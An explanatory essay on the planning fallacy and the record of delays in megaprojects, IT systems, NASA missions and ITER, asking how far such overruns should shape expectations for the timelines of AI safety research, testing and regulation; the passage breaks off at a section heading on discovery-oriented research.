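# What megaproject overruns imply for the timelines of AI safety programmes

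## What is the planning fallacy, and what is the outside view?

The planning fallacy is the tendency to predict that one's own task will finish sooner than similar tasks have, even when one knows how long they took. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote that scientists and writers are notorious for it, and noted the same bias in engineers' estimates of repair times at power stations. The best-known examples are megaprojects such as railways, tunnels, opera houses and computer systems, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more and often open years late. People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) also set dates for research results, tests and laws. Whether we should doubt those dates too depends partly on why other projects run late.

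In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recalls meeting the problem in his own work. In the 1970s he persuaded officials at the Israeli Ministry of Education that high schools should teach judgment and decision making, and he assembled a team to write the curriculum and a textbook. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. He asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to give the ministry a finished draft, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert in curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that all the finishers he could think of had taken between seven and ten years. He ranked Kahneman's team slightly below average.

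Minutes earlier, Fox's own estimate had been similar to everyone else's. He knew the record but had not connected it with his forecast. The team talked for a few minutes and carried on. It finished the textbook eight years later, by which time the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book. In an earlier account by Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo, reproduced in the blog post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, the year is 1976 and the group "quietly dropped" Fox's forecast from discussion.

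The story proves little by itself. Fox was working from memory, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of his figure a fluke. Kahneman claims only that a planner can learn from a well-chosen set of past cases roughly how long a project will take, and in this case could have learned that two years was far too short.

Students finishing a thesis supply better evidence, because researchers recorded their predictions in advance. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were in the last semester of an honours thesis and asked when they would submit. The course coordinator logged the actual dates. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5. These averages leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later, so the real gap was wider. Only 29.7% finished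 by the date they had predicted, and fewer than half finished by the date they gave when told to assume that everything would go as poorly as it possibly could. Students who predicted a longer wait tended to take longer (the correlation was 0.77), but the predicted dates were too early on average.

Buehler and colleagues ran further experiments to explain this optimism. Students who knew that someone would check their accuracy were just as optimistic, which counts against the idea that they were merely trying to look good. When another group thought aloud while predicting, 71% of their thoughts concerned plans for the task and 7% concerned past experience. Reminding students of past assignments did little. The bias disappeared when students had to say when they would finish a new assignment if they kept to their usual habits, and then describe how that might happen. Their predictions and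 completion times both averaged 7.0 days, while students without this prompt predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. The averages matched because overestimates balanced underestimates, but the typical error was still about two days, as large as without the prompt. A planner who consults past records can therefore expect to remove the bias towards early dates, but not to predict any single date precisely.

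### Two views of a plan, and how to measure lateness

An inside view is a forecast based on the details of the plan at hand, such as estimating that a book will take about two more years from the number of chapters written and the number left. An outside view is a forecast based on the results of similar past projects, which might give the same book a 40% chance of never being finished and otherwise seven to ten years. Kahneman and Tversky called these the "internal" and "external" approaches in 1977. The present names date from around 1993, by Lovallo's recollection in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*.

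Inside-view forecasts tend to be too early partly because small risks add up. As Kahneman and Tversky point out, a building opens on time only if no late delivery, strike or bad weather delays it. Suppose ten such mishaps could each delay the work, independently, with a probability of 10%. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A planner who correctly judges each mishap unlikely, and so ignores it, will overlook that some delay is likely. Adding a safety margin seldom fixes this, because people adjust too little from their original estimate. The outside view doesn't require a list of mishaps, because it uses the durations of finished projects, which already include any delays.

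A hypothetical case illustrates the other terms. An agency approves a plan to build a set of tests for AI systems in 12 months.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class | The completed projects with which a planner compares the new one | Ten earlier test-building projects, each also planned at 12 months |
| Baseline | The date or budget from which one measures an overrun, normally the one in force at approval | The agency first spoke of 9 months but approved 12, so lateness counts from month 12 |
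| Schedule ratio | Actual duration divided by planned duration | 18 months against a planned 12 gives 1.5 |
| P50 | The date that a project has a 50% chance of meeting | Five of the ten earlier projects finished within 15 months, so P50 is month 15 |
| P80 | The date that a project has an 80% chance of meeting | Eight of the ten finished within 21 months, so P80 is month 21 |

The size of an overrun can depend mostly on which budget is used as the baseline. The Sydney Opera House cost 102 million Australian dollars against a published budget of seven million, an overrun of about 1,400%. But *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) quotes the architect's son, who says that politicians had published an eighth of the real budget. He puts the overrun against the real budget at about 100%.

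P50 and P80 should come from the record of past projects, not from how confident people feel. In a later study by Buehler's group, summarised in the essay *Planning Fallacy*, students gave the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure they would finish a project. 13% finished by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date and 45% by their 99% date.

The schedule ratio is useful because it puts different kinds of projects on one scale. Kahneman and Tversky noticed that a planner estimating the cost of a novel product finds no obvious peers for it, but one estimating the percentage by which such plans overrun can draw on projects in quite different technologies. They also conceded that some questions have almost no record to consult, such as when someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia. Some AI safety research looks more like the search for that cure than like building a motorway.

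### Three explanations of overruns

Optimism bias is a sincere tendency to make forecasts that are too favourable. If it causes overruns, they should occur even where nobody gains from a short estimate, and they should shrink where forecasters get quick, clear feedback. The thesis students fit the first prediction, since neither funding nor approval for a thesis depended on the date they forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues support the second with the example of meteorologists, who have no reason to lie, learn every day whether they were right, and show little bias.

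Strategic misrepresentation is deliberate understatement of a project's cost or time to win approval. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies megaprojects at Oxford, argued for this explanation over Kahneman's, which was optimism, in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2003. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) recounts the dispute and quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates always came out low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Flyvbjerg says he and Kahneman eventually agreed that both causes contribute. Optimism dominates when stakes and political pressure are low. As they rise, misrepresentation adds to optimism and often outweighs it.

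If this explanation is right, overruns should be worst where promoters compete for money. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compare rail promoters, who typically compete for discretionary grants, with road agencies, which receive block grants. Cost overruns on rail are about twice those on roads. In a study of 234 traffic forecasts, "deliberately slanted forecasts" were a main stated cause of error for a quarter of the rail projects and none of the road projects.

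A third possible explanation is selection. When the most optimistic proposal wins, approved plans are too short, even if no bidder is lying or self-deceived. Suppose five teams bid to build the same set of tests, which would take any of them 24 months. Their honest estimates are 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32 months, which average 24. The funder picks the team that estimated 16 months, and the work takes 24, so the schedule ratio is 1.5 although the bidders as a group were unbiased.

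Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, prove the general case. Even if forecasts are right on average across all candidate projects, they overestimate the payoffs of approved projects on average when a decision-maker is more likely to approve projects with high forecasts. This overestimate grows as the decision-maker requires a higher forecast payoff for approval. To see how large the effect could be, they took 461 proposed Swedish road and rail investments, added random errors to the costs and benefits, and picked the 100 that looked best. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the chosen projects cost about 15% more than forecast on average. At 50%, the overrun was about 30%, well within the range reported in studies of real transport projects.

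This undercuts an important argument in the case against planners. Flyvbjerg (2006) argued in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* that honest technical errors would average out near zero, and that since real errors do not, the forecasts must be biased. Eliasson and Fosgerau show that this conclusion does not follow. Selection also predicts larger overruns where competition is stiffer, so it explains the contrast between rail and road about as well as lying does. The remaining evidence of deceit is testimony, such as the engineer's remark and the causes stated in the traffic study, and Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that there is substantial evidence of this kind.

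Selection also has limits as an explanation. Eliasson and Fosgerau model costs and benefits, and their result applies to time only to the extent that a short schedule helps a proposal win. Jørgensen makes the same case for hours of work on software projects in *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*. Selection cannot explain the forecasts of the thesis students or Kahneman's team, who were all well into their projects when they made them, so something like optimism bias must have affected those forecasts.

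Sincere optimism and deliberate understatement need different remedies. A sincere optimist wants the right answer and will use the record of past projects if shown it. Reference class forecasting is based on this idea. The planner picks comparable past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. A promoter who deliberately gives a low estimate already knows the record, so the funder has to correct the estimate and change what the promoter stands to gain. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a British proposal that local authorities should pay at least 10% of the cost of any scheme they propose, or 25% for light rail, and they also call for independent review of forecasts.

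Selection favours overoptimistic estimates even when forecasters are honest and have good incentives, so the funder has to mark down the winning estimate. Setting a stricter threshold for approval after a run of disappointments makes the gap between estimates and outcomes larger. Adding the same percentage to the estimated cost of every proposal gives the funder a more accurate total, but it doesn't change how the proposals rank.

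Someone who only wants a finish date can skip part of this diagnosis, because the overruns of past approved projects already reflect all three effects. A correction based on those overruns covers all three, provided that the new project went through a similar contest for approval. Many AI safety plans did not go through one. A research group that sets its own target, without having to outbid rivals or win a minister's support, is exposed mainly to optimism, and a correction based on railway overruns might push its date too far out.

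### Dated plans in AI safety

From here on, a safety programme means any planned effort to make AI safer that has a stated goal and a date. There are three kinds. The first is a research agenda, in which a company or institute undertakes to solve a technical problem, such as how to tell whether an AI system is deceiving its operators, by a certain year. The second is a testing regime, in which a developer or government body promises to have tests for dangerous capabilities ready before some release or threshold. The third is a law with its standards, in which legislators set the date when duties begin and committees write the technical documents that companies need in order to comply.

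The dates in these programmes are not equally binding. In one of Buehler and colleagues' experiments, 80.6% of the 62 students with an outside deadline met it, but only 38.7% finished by the earlier date they had predicted. A research group's target is like the students' predictions, while a date in a statute is more like the outside deadline, at least while legislators keep to it.

A project can miss its plan in four ways. It can finish late. Its managers can descope it, meeting the date by delivering less than they planned, say tests for two dangerous capabilities instead of five. They can redefine its goal, so that a draft protocol now counts as "tests in place". Or they can cancel it. A project can miss in more than one way, as the Sydney Opera House did when it opened ten years late and scaled down.

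The schedule ratio measures only lateness. A programme that finishes on time by cutting or redefining its scope scores a perfect 1.0, and a cancelled programme has no ratio, so it drops out of the average, as the four missing theses did. Fox's record illustrates how much these omissions can matter. If 40 teams in 100 never finish, the fiftieth to finish is among the slowest of the 60 that do, and P50 falls well into the range of seven to ten years. P80 does not exist, because only 60 teams ever finish.

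## How late do large infrastructure and software projects finish?

Large infrastructure and software projects typically take 20% to 50% longer than planned, and some take more than twice as long. The evidence is limited because most researchers have measured cost overruns rather than delays, and some well-known figures combine the two. For example, strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a review of a 2023 book by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, reports that 91.5% of more than 16,000 projects went over budget, over schedule or both, but that figure doesn't show how many were late.

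Delay is easier to compare across projects than cost. Locatelli (2018) points out in *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* that cost comparisons have to be adjusted for inflation, exchange rates and financing terms, while construction time needs no such adjustment.

The table below lists schedule and cost figures in separate columns. The figures for nuclear projects and mines come from *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), which Oxford Global Projects wrote for a Swiss energy foundation. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (Flyvbjerg, Stewart and Budzier) gives the delays for transport projects, dams and the Olympics, and both figures for one of the IT rows, but omits most of the sample sizes. The cost figures for transport and dams come from Locatelli's review of earlier research. A 40% delay is a schedule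 ratio of 1.4.

| Project type | Delay (time) | Projects timed | Cost overrun (money) | Projects costed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | average 45% | not given | mean 45% | 58 |
| Roads | average 38% | not given | mean 20% | 167 |
| Bridges and tunnels | average 23% | not given | mean 34% | 33 |
| Dams | average 44% | not given | mean 96%, median 27% | 245 |
| Nuclear plants | median 40% | 177 | median 68% | 194 |
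| Nuclear waste storage, high-level | median 41% | 14 | median 40% | 11 |
| Nuclear waste storage, low- and intermediate-level | median 40% | 9 | median 73% | 11 |
| Deep underground mines | median 50% | 15 | median 0% | 20 |
| Olympic Games | 0% | not given | mean 156%, median 90% | 19 |
| IT, mostly public sector (2011) | not given | not given | mean 27% | 1,471 |
| IT, public sector (2012) | typically 24% | 1,355 | typically 0% | 1,355 |
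| IT, major projects (2016) | average 37% | not given | average 107% | not given |
| IT, public and private (2022) | not given | 962 | mean 80%, median 0% | 4,677 |

Apart from the Olympics, every delay in the table lies between 23% and 50%, while cost overruns range from zero to more than 100%. If these records apply to AI safety work at all, choosing railways, dams or reactors as the reference class makes little difference to the typical delay, and a 12-month plan would take about 15 to 18 months. The choice would matter much more for a budget forecast.

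Managers can often spend money to save time, which may be one reason why cost overruns and delays differ. The Olympics are the extreme case because the opening date cannot move, so managers can only "throw more money at problems", as Flyvbjerg and his co-authors write. Deep mines show the opposite pattern, with a median cost overrun of zero and a median delay of 50%, though the samples are small. Among nuclear projects, cost overruns rose by about 11 percentage points for every 10% of delay. But the correlation was only 0.39, so differences in delay account for about 15% of the variation in cost overruns. Cost overruns are therefore a poor guide to delays when delay figures are missing.

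Projects also vary widely around the average. The nuclear waste storage study gives the full distribution of delays for 200 nuclear plants and waste stores, measured from the decision to build. About 10% of the projects finished no more than 2% late. Half were more than 40% late, a fifth were more than 104% late, and one in twenty was more than 163% late. The worst took 23 times as long as planned. On this record, a reactor with a five-year plan has a 50% chance of finishing within seven years and an 80% chance of finishing within just over ten. For Switzerland's planned waste repository, which has a 30-year schedule, the equivalent figures are 42 and 61 years.

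Even these figures probably understate the industry's delays. The study covered 77 waste stores but had usable durations for only 23. Some of the others, such as Yucca Mountain in Nevada, have never opened.

Nearly all the delay figures in the table come from Flyvbjerg's group at Oxford and its associates, whose databases overlap. A separate team at Boston University, led by Benjamin Sovacool, studied 662 energy projects in 83 countries. On average, the projects cost 40% more than expected and took almost two years longer, as Hurley reports in the university's summary. Nuclear plants had the longest delays, while solar farms and transmission lines often finished early or under budget. A planner who used all energy projects as a single reference class would therefore be too pessimistic about solar farms and too optimistic about reactors.

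### The record of IT projects

In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) compared plans with results for 1,471 IT projects. Public agencies ran 92% of them, and 83% were in the United States. The average cost overrun was 27%, but one project in six overran its budget by 200% on average and its schedule by almost 70%. Flyvbjerg and Budzier call these projects "black swans", Nassim Nicholas Taleb's term for rare events with a large impact. The black swans alone would contribute 33 percentage points to the average cost overrun, so the other projects must have come in about 8% under budget on average.

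The 70% applies only to the projects with the worst costs. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) gives a typical delay for 1,355 public-sector IT projects. The typical project kept to its budget and took 24% longer than planned. (The article calls the 24% an average in the text and a median in a table.) The 18% of projects classed as black swans had a median cost overrun of 130% but a median delay of only 41%. On a plan of 35 months, the average duration in the sample, the typical project would take about 43 months and the typical black swan about 49. Because Budzier and Flyvbjerg sorted the projects by cost, the projects that finished latest may be different ones, and the article doesn't show how late they were.

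Older research mostly found similar delays. *Double Whammy* (2013) cites a group of ten studies with a schedule overrun of 22%. The literature review in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) lists a survey of 89 in-house software projects with an average overrun of 23%. It also lists an exception, a set of 106 software projects at one company that took twice as long as estimated on average, the slowest of which overran by nearly 700%. Differences between organisations may therefore be larger than differences between kinds of project, so a team's own record is worth checking before an industry average.

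Cancelled projects are again a problem. The 2022 study leaves them out because organisations seldom record their final results. Budzier and Flyvbjerg describe one such project, a £1 billion British contract awarded in 1996 to change how 20,000 post offices paid benefits to 17 million people. Within months, managers had extended the development time from seven months to twelve. The government abandoned the project in May 1999, when the latest forecast put it three years behind schedule.

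Some projects that stayed within budget may also have delivered less than planned. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that in the preceding four years, half of public-sector IT projects, which they call "starved", had lost 75% of their budgets on average. A project that loses that much has probably had its scope cut.

### Fat tails and the Pareto formula

A distribution has a fat tail when extreme values are far more common than on a bell curve. Of the public-sector IT projects, 18% went over budget by more than 25%, whereas a bell curve fitted to the same projects would put 99.3% of them between 30% under budget and 25% over.

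Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues collected data on 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014 to find the shape of this tail. About half the projects came from firms and half from US government agencies, through freedom of information requests. The team could divide actual cost by estimated cost for 4,677 of them. The median ratio was 1.0, so overruns were about as common as underruns, but the mean was 1.8. The largest ratio was 280, for workflow software that had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000. The tails looked much the same when the team split the sample into small, medium and large projects, so small budgets, which can easily produce huge ratios, do not seem to explain the whole tail.

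They found that a Pareto distribution, also called a power law, fits the tail well. In a Pareto tail that starts at a ratio m, the chance that a project's final ratio X exceeds some higher value y is

P(X > y) = (m/y)^α

The exponent α sets how fat the tail is, and a smaller α means that extreme overruns are more common. Suppose a project has already passed a ratio x. The chance that it will also pass y is then (x/y)^α. Summing these chances over all values of y above x gives the expected further overrun, x/(α − 1). Adding the x that the project has already reached gives its expected final ratio:

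E(X | X > x) = αx/(α − 1), for α above 1

If α is 1 or less, the sum grows without limit and the mean is infinite.

For IT projects that have cost at least twice their estimate, the team's fit gives α = 1.3. (The paper prints 2.3, the exponent of the density curve, which is one higher.) A project budgeted at $10 million that has already spent $20 million has an expected final cost of 1.3 × 2 ÷ 0.3, or about 8.7 times the budget, which is $87 million. The expected further overrun grows as the project overruns, so if spending reaches $40 million, the expected final cost doubles to about $173 million. Most projects that double their budget finish well below the average of 8.7 times, which a few very large overruns pull up. About 59% finish for less than four times their budget.

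The widely quoted exponents are all for cost and don't apply to schedules. The same team fitted a Pareto tail to 962 IT schedules and got a much thinner one, with α = 2.3 (3.3 as printed). If a 12-month project of this kind is still unfinished at month 24, its expected total duration is 2.3 × 2 ÷ 1.3, or about 3.5 times the plan, which is 42 months. A late project may therefore still be far from done. But only about 20% of projects that have taken twice as long as planned go on to take four times as long, against 41% for the corresponding doubling of cost. The tail is also thinner for delays than for costs in the nuclear data.

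The Pareto curve is also less well supported for schedules than for costs. For costs, the team found that it fitted better than a lognormal curve, which is also skewed but has a thinner tail. For schedules, they report only that the data are compatible with a Pareto curve. The earlier study of 106 software projects concluded that its schedule ratios were lognormal.

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) compared costs across 23 project types and found that only IT had a tail exponent (α) at or below 1, which implies an infinite mean. Percival, summarising the paper in a newsletter, puts the exponent at 0.92, based on 5,360 IT projects in a sample of 11,011. Only about 41% of the IT projects went over budget, compared with 97% of nuclear power projects, but 18% of the IT projects overran by more than half, and those overran by 453% on average.

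Every project's cost is finite, since sponsors eventually run out of money or patience. In practice, an infinite mean implies that the average of past projects never settles, because sooner or later a new extreme case shifts it. The IT averages in the table, at 27%, 80% and 107%, vary about as much as one would expect from this, although differences between the samples may also contribute. Whether IT costs have a finite mean depends partly on where one decides that the tail begins. In the 2022 data, the estimate of α was 1.3 for projects that had at least doubled their budgets, but it fell below 1, the level at which the mean becomes infinite, when the team started the fit anywhere between about 7 and 19 times the budget.

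### How one fault spreads

Extreme overruns may happen because the parts of a project depend on each other. Flyvbjerg and Budzier give the example of the Airbus A380, which had 98,000 cables and more than 300 miles of wiring. Partway through, its developers learned that the German and Spanish sites were using an older version of the design software than the British and French sites. Configuration problems followed, and Airbus announced a six-month delay in 2005 and another in 2006. By 2010, Airbus had still not caught up with its production plans.

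The 2022 study proposes this spreading of faults as the cause of the fat tail in IT costs. It compares the process to a forest fire, in which the damage from a lightning strike depends on how many other clumps of trees are connected to the one that was hit. The team simulated an IT system with 300 components, each with a planned cost of one unit. About half the components had no dependents, most of the rest had between one and five, one had 25 and one had 75. In each run, one randomly chosen component had an overrun of random size, and every component that depended on it, directly or indirectly, had an overrun of the same size. Over 5,000 runs, the total costs formed a Pareto tail with α = 1.5, close to the 1.3 in the real data.

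The simulation shows that spreading faults could produce a fat tail, but not that they did so in real projects. The team did not trace faults through any project, and they say the mechanism remains untested. They also built some of the extreme overruns into the simulation by letting the first overrun add up to 280 units to a component with a planned cost of one. The simulated tail began at about 29 times a project's budget, whereas the real one began at twice the budget.

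The mechanism may also explain why delays have thinner tails than cost overruns. If a fault adds $1 million to the cost of each of 75 components, the project costs $75 million more. If the fault delays each component by a month and teams work on all 75 at once, the project finishes about a month late. Costs add up across components, but the finish date depends only on the longest chain of tasks that must be done in sequence, which planners call the critical path. Other tasks can slip somewhat without delaying the project.

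*Local network growth* (2026) studies how delays spread, using data from 77 construction projects worth more than $10 billion in total, with schedules of about 100 to 16,000 activities. In the paper's model, a delay stays local below a certain threshold, but above it one delay can set off others across the project. The data fit this pattern, with delays affecting under 1% of activities in projects below the threshold and up to 15% in the worst cases above it. Because the delays are real, they are better evidence for the mechanism than a simulation, but the paper counts late activities and doesn't measure how late the projects finished.

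Vazquez (2023), in *Emerge of scaling in project schedules*, tries to derive the delay of a whole project from the delays of its activities. He took the schedules of 118 construction projects, each with at least 1,000 activities, and found that the planned lengths of activities have a fat tail: most are short and a few are very long. He then used a formula for the delays of individual activities, fitted to earlier data, to calculate how late each project would be. The modelled delays are implausibly long. Most of the projects have only about a 5% chance of finishing less than roughly ten years late, and one has the same chance of finishing less than 42 years late. The model doesn't account for managers moving staff, reordering tasks and cutting scope when work falls behind.

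Vazquez also proposes a general formula for the chance that a project finishes no more than z days late:

G(z) = exp(−(z_c/z)^(1/s))

Here z_c is the typical delay and s sets how fat the tail is. He argues that s = 1 when activity delays are lognormal, which would make the mean project delay infinite. That step is doubtful because, in standard extreme value theory, the largest of many lognormal delays follows a distribution with a thinner tail and a finite mean.

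Vazquez's more useful point is that the schedule ratio, actual duration divided by planned duration, rests on the assumption that a project planned to take twice as long will typically be twice as late. In his model, the typical delay depends instead on the length of the longest activity and, weakly, on the number of activities. A project with 32 times as many activities, and the same longest one, has about twice the typical delay. If he is right, applying the schedule ratios of ten-year railways to a one-year software task could mislead a planner even if both kinds of work were equally prone to delay. Vazquez says his alternative still needs testing against historical data.

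### The dispute over the figures

In 2018 Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction, attacked the research behind many of these figures, calling some of its findings myths and "fake news". Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (2018). The argument is about costs, but its three main points also apply to delays.

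Flyvbjerg's group measures cost overruns from the budget at the decision to build. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui say that this inflates the overruns, and prefer the budget in the construction contract, which comes later and is usually higher. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that the right baseline depends on whether the question is how well the contractor performed, which calls for the contract budget, or whether the people who approved the project had good information, which calls for the earlier one. They add that politicians often commit themselves before the formal decision, when estimates are lower still, so the group's figures may understate the overruns.

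Their answer is convincing, as long as users of the data choose the baseline that fits their question. In the post office project, a finish in month 12 would have been 71% late against the original seven-month plan and exactly on time against the revised one. Someone deciding whether to believe the date in an AI company's announcement needs overruns measured from announced dates, because overruns measured from later, revised plans would make the date look more reliable than it is.

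Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also object that the 258 transport projects in the original study do not represent the wider population. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree, and note that they said so in 2002. They include every project with reliable data, because a random sample is rarely possible. They also reject the five studies of American highways that the critics offer as larger samples, saying that three did not yet exist in 2002, one was smaller, and all used different baselines.

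This is a better defence of the group's conduct than of its numbers. A sample that depends on who keeps and shares good records could be biased in either direction. For the 2022 IT study, the team approached 367 firms and 29 agreed to take part. The team suspects these firms manage projects better than most, so the typical record is worse than the study found. That is plausible, but nobody has checked it. Results also vary by country. Locatelli lists average rail cost overruns of 11% in the Netherlands and 48% in South Korea. The evidence that large projects usually overrun is stronger. Flyvbjerg's group found cost overruns in 86% of the transport projects it studied, and an earlier study by Love himself found them in 95%.

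Researchers disagree most deeply about what causes overruns. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui blame changes of scope and the complexity of projects. According to Locatelli, Love accepts that optimism and misrepresentation play some part, but thinks they cannot explain overruns alone and that researchers should study how several causes interact. Flyvbjerg and colleagues maintain that the root cause is bias. They argue that scope changes and difficult ground conditions are common enough for planners to expect them, so a plan that makes no allowance for them is too optimistic. As evidence, they point out that the overwhelming majority of errors are overruns, and that some planners have admitted to deliberately giving low estimates.

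The lopsided errors do not settle the dispute, because the selection effect that Eliasson and Fosgerau describe would also produce them. The two camps may also be describing different steps in the same process, since an optimistic planner can leave no room in the schedule for a change of scope, which then delays the project.

The relevance of this record to AI safety depends on why projects overrun. If the main cause is bias in human planners, people who plan safety research probably share it, even if their work is very different from building a railway. If the main causes are changes of scope and technical complexity, the record is a guide only to safety programmes that face similar complications.

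## Do scientific research programmes run late in the same way?

Programmes that build scientific instruments often run late, much as construction projects do. Programmes that set out to discover something are harder to predict, because some finish early, some change their goal and some never finish. AI safety research includes both sorts of work. A team building a set of tests can list the parts in advance and see when each one is done, but a team looking for a way to tell whether an AI system is deceiving its operators doesn't yet know which method will work, so it can't list the steps.

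### NASA's record

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reported every year since 2009 on NASA's largest projects. It measures delay from the baseline NASA sets when it approves a project for construction. In the latest report, *NASA* (2026), the 18 projects in development are a combined 14 years behind their original baselines, an average of about nine months. But five projects account for all of the delay. Of the other 13, twelve show no delay and one launched early.

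GAO counted the Roman Space Telescope among the five late projects because NASA had committed only to launching it by May 2027. But it launched on 30 August 2026, according to JPL's *NASA’s Dark Universe-Seeking Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope Launches* (2026), about two months ahead of its original baseline. Five of the 18 projects have now flown.

| Project | Original baseline | Flew | Delay |
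|---|---|---|---|
| Interstellar Mapping and Acceleration Probe | December 2025 | September 2025 | 3 months early |
| Roman Space Telescope | October 2026 | August 2026 | 2 months early |
| NISAR, a radar satellite built with India | September 2022 | July 2025 | 34 months |
| Orion crew capsule | April 2023 | April 2026 | 36 months |
| Low Boom Flight Demonstrator, a quiet supersonic aircraft | January 2022 | October 2025 | 45 months |

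These five were 22 months late on average. The 13 unfinished projects average about four months late, but this doesn't show that they are better run. Some have only just started, and GAO notes that new projects seldom report delays in their first year. Four others show no delay because NASA cancelled, stopped or paused them before they could miss their dates. One of the four is a launch tower for Moon rockets, and its contractor was behind schedule when NASA halted the work in February 2026.

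The total delay can also fall without any project speeding up. It fell from 20.9 years in 2023 to 14.5 in 2024, mainly because two projects, the Space Launch System rocket and its ground equipment, reached their goals and dropped out of the count, according to GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2024). Orion, NISAR and the supersonic aircraft will soon drop out too, removing another 9.5 years.

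Delays can differ widely even between teams with the same job. NASA hired SpaceX and Boeing to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, with target dates of April and August 2017 respectively. SpaceX met its goal in November 2020, more than three years late. In July 2026, Boeing was still aiming for that autumn, which would be nine years late.

NASA cancels few projects once it has approved them for construction. Of the 52 that have left development since GAO's reports began, it cancelled three, or about 6%, whereas Seymour Fox recalled that 40% of curriculum teams never finished. But NASA sets the baseline for measuring delays only after a team has completed its technology development and a preliminary design, so the riskiest research comes before any delay is counted. Another 17 major projects are still at that earlier stage. NASA has paused or stopped work on four of them,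 including the plan to bring rock samples back from Mars, and none of the four will count as late because they have no baseline. A safety research agenda that announces a date before anyone has a working method is more like these 17 projects than the 52.

The James Webb Space Telescope launched in December 2021, 90 months later than originally planned, according to GAO's *Lessons from Ongoing Major Projects Can Inform Management of Future Space Telescopes* (2021). That puts the planned date in June 2014. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021) reports that costs grew by 95% from the official baseline, to $9.7 billion. A 2019 Associated Press story carried by Fox News gives an earlier launch target of 2007 and early cost estimates as low as $1 billion. By those figures, the telescope was 14 years late and cost nearly ten times the lowest estimate. GAO attributes the problems partly to the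 telescope's complexity and partly to poor workmanship.

The Webb team knew that one of its later launch dates, March 2021, was unrealistic. In October 2019 it calculated a 12% chance of launching by then, whereas NASA bases its schedules on a 70% chance, according to Space.com's *NASA's James Webb Space Telescope may miss March 2021 launch*. A 70% chance would have required a July 2021 date, which the telescope also missed, but the project did not intend to move the launch because of that analysis alone.

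### ITER

ITER is an experimental reactor that the European Union and six other partners are building in southern France. It is meant to show that nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, can release ten times as much power as operators use to heat the fuel. The plan then was to build it between 2008 and 2016, according to GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2007).

ITER's first big milestone was "first plasma", when the machine would first create the superheated gas in which fusion happens. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that the date slipped from 2016 to 2019, then 2020, then 2025. In 2024, ITER's managers replaced the milestone with a "start of research operations" in 2034. Sources disagree about the original date. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) gives 2018 for first plasma, while the Congressional Research Service's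 *ITER* (2025) puts the first experiments in 2020. Whichever original date is right, a 2034 start would be at least 14 years late.

The size of the delay also depends on the milestone. The dates below come from ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024), and the schedule ratios are measured from 2016, when the previous plan took effect.

| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan | Schedule ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
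| First operation | 2025 | 2034 | 2.0 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 | 1.2 |
| Fusion with deuterium alone | about 2035 | 2035 | 1.0 |
| Fusion with deuterium and tritium, the full-power fuel | 2035 | 2039 | 1.2 |

The first row overstates the slippage. First plasma in 2025 would have been a brief test at less than 1% of the full current, in a machine that still lacked important parts, whereas the 2034 machine will be ready for more than two years of experiments. The other rows probably understate ITER's delays, because all their new dates are still in the future and every earlier plan slipped.

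ITER blames its delay on the pandemic, faulty components, the difficulty of making parts that nobody had made before, and planning that was "too optimistic". Apart from the pandemic, these are familiar causes of delay in construction. ITER also says it had been clear since October 2020 that the 2025 date was out of reach, but that date stayed in the official schedule for nearly four years, until the project produced a replacement plan in 2024.

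ITER's governing council has since signalled its overall approval of the 2024 schedule, according to Barabaschi (2025), the project's director-general. Crews lowered the sixth of the reactor core's nine sections into place in July 2026, almost six months ahead of schedule. They installed the seventh in late November and expect to place the last two by the second quarter of 2027, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026). ITER attributes the faster pace to practice, since each lift repeats the last. Crews must next join the nine sections into a ring, which they have not done before.

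### When the goal is to find something out

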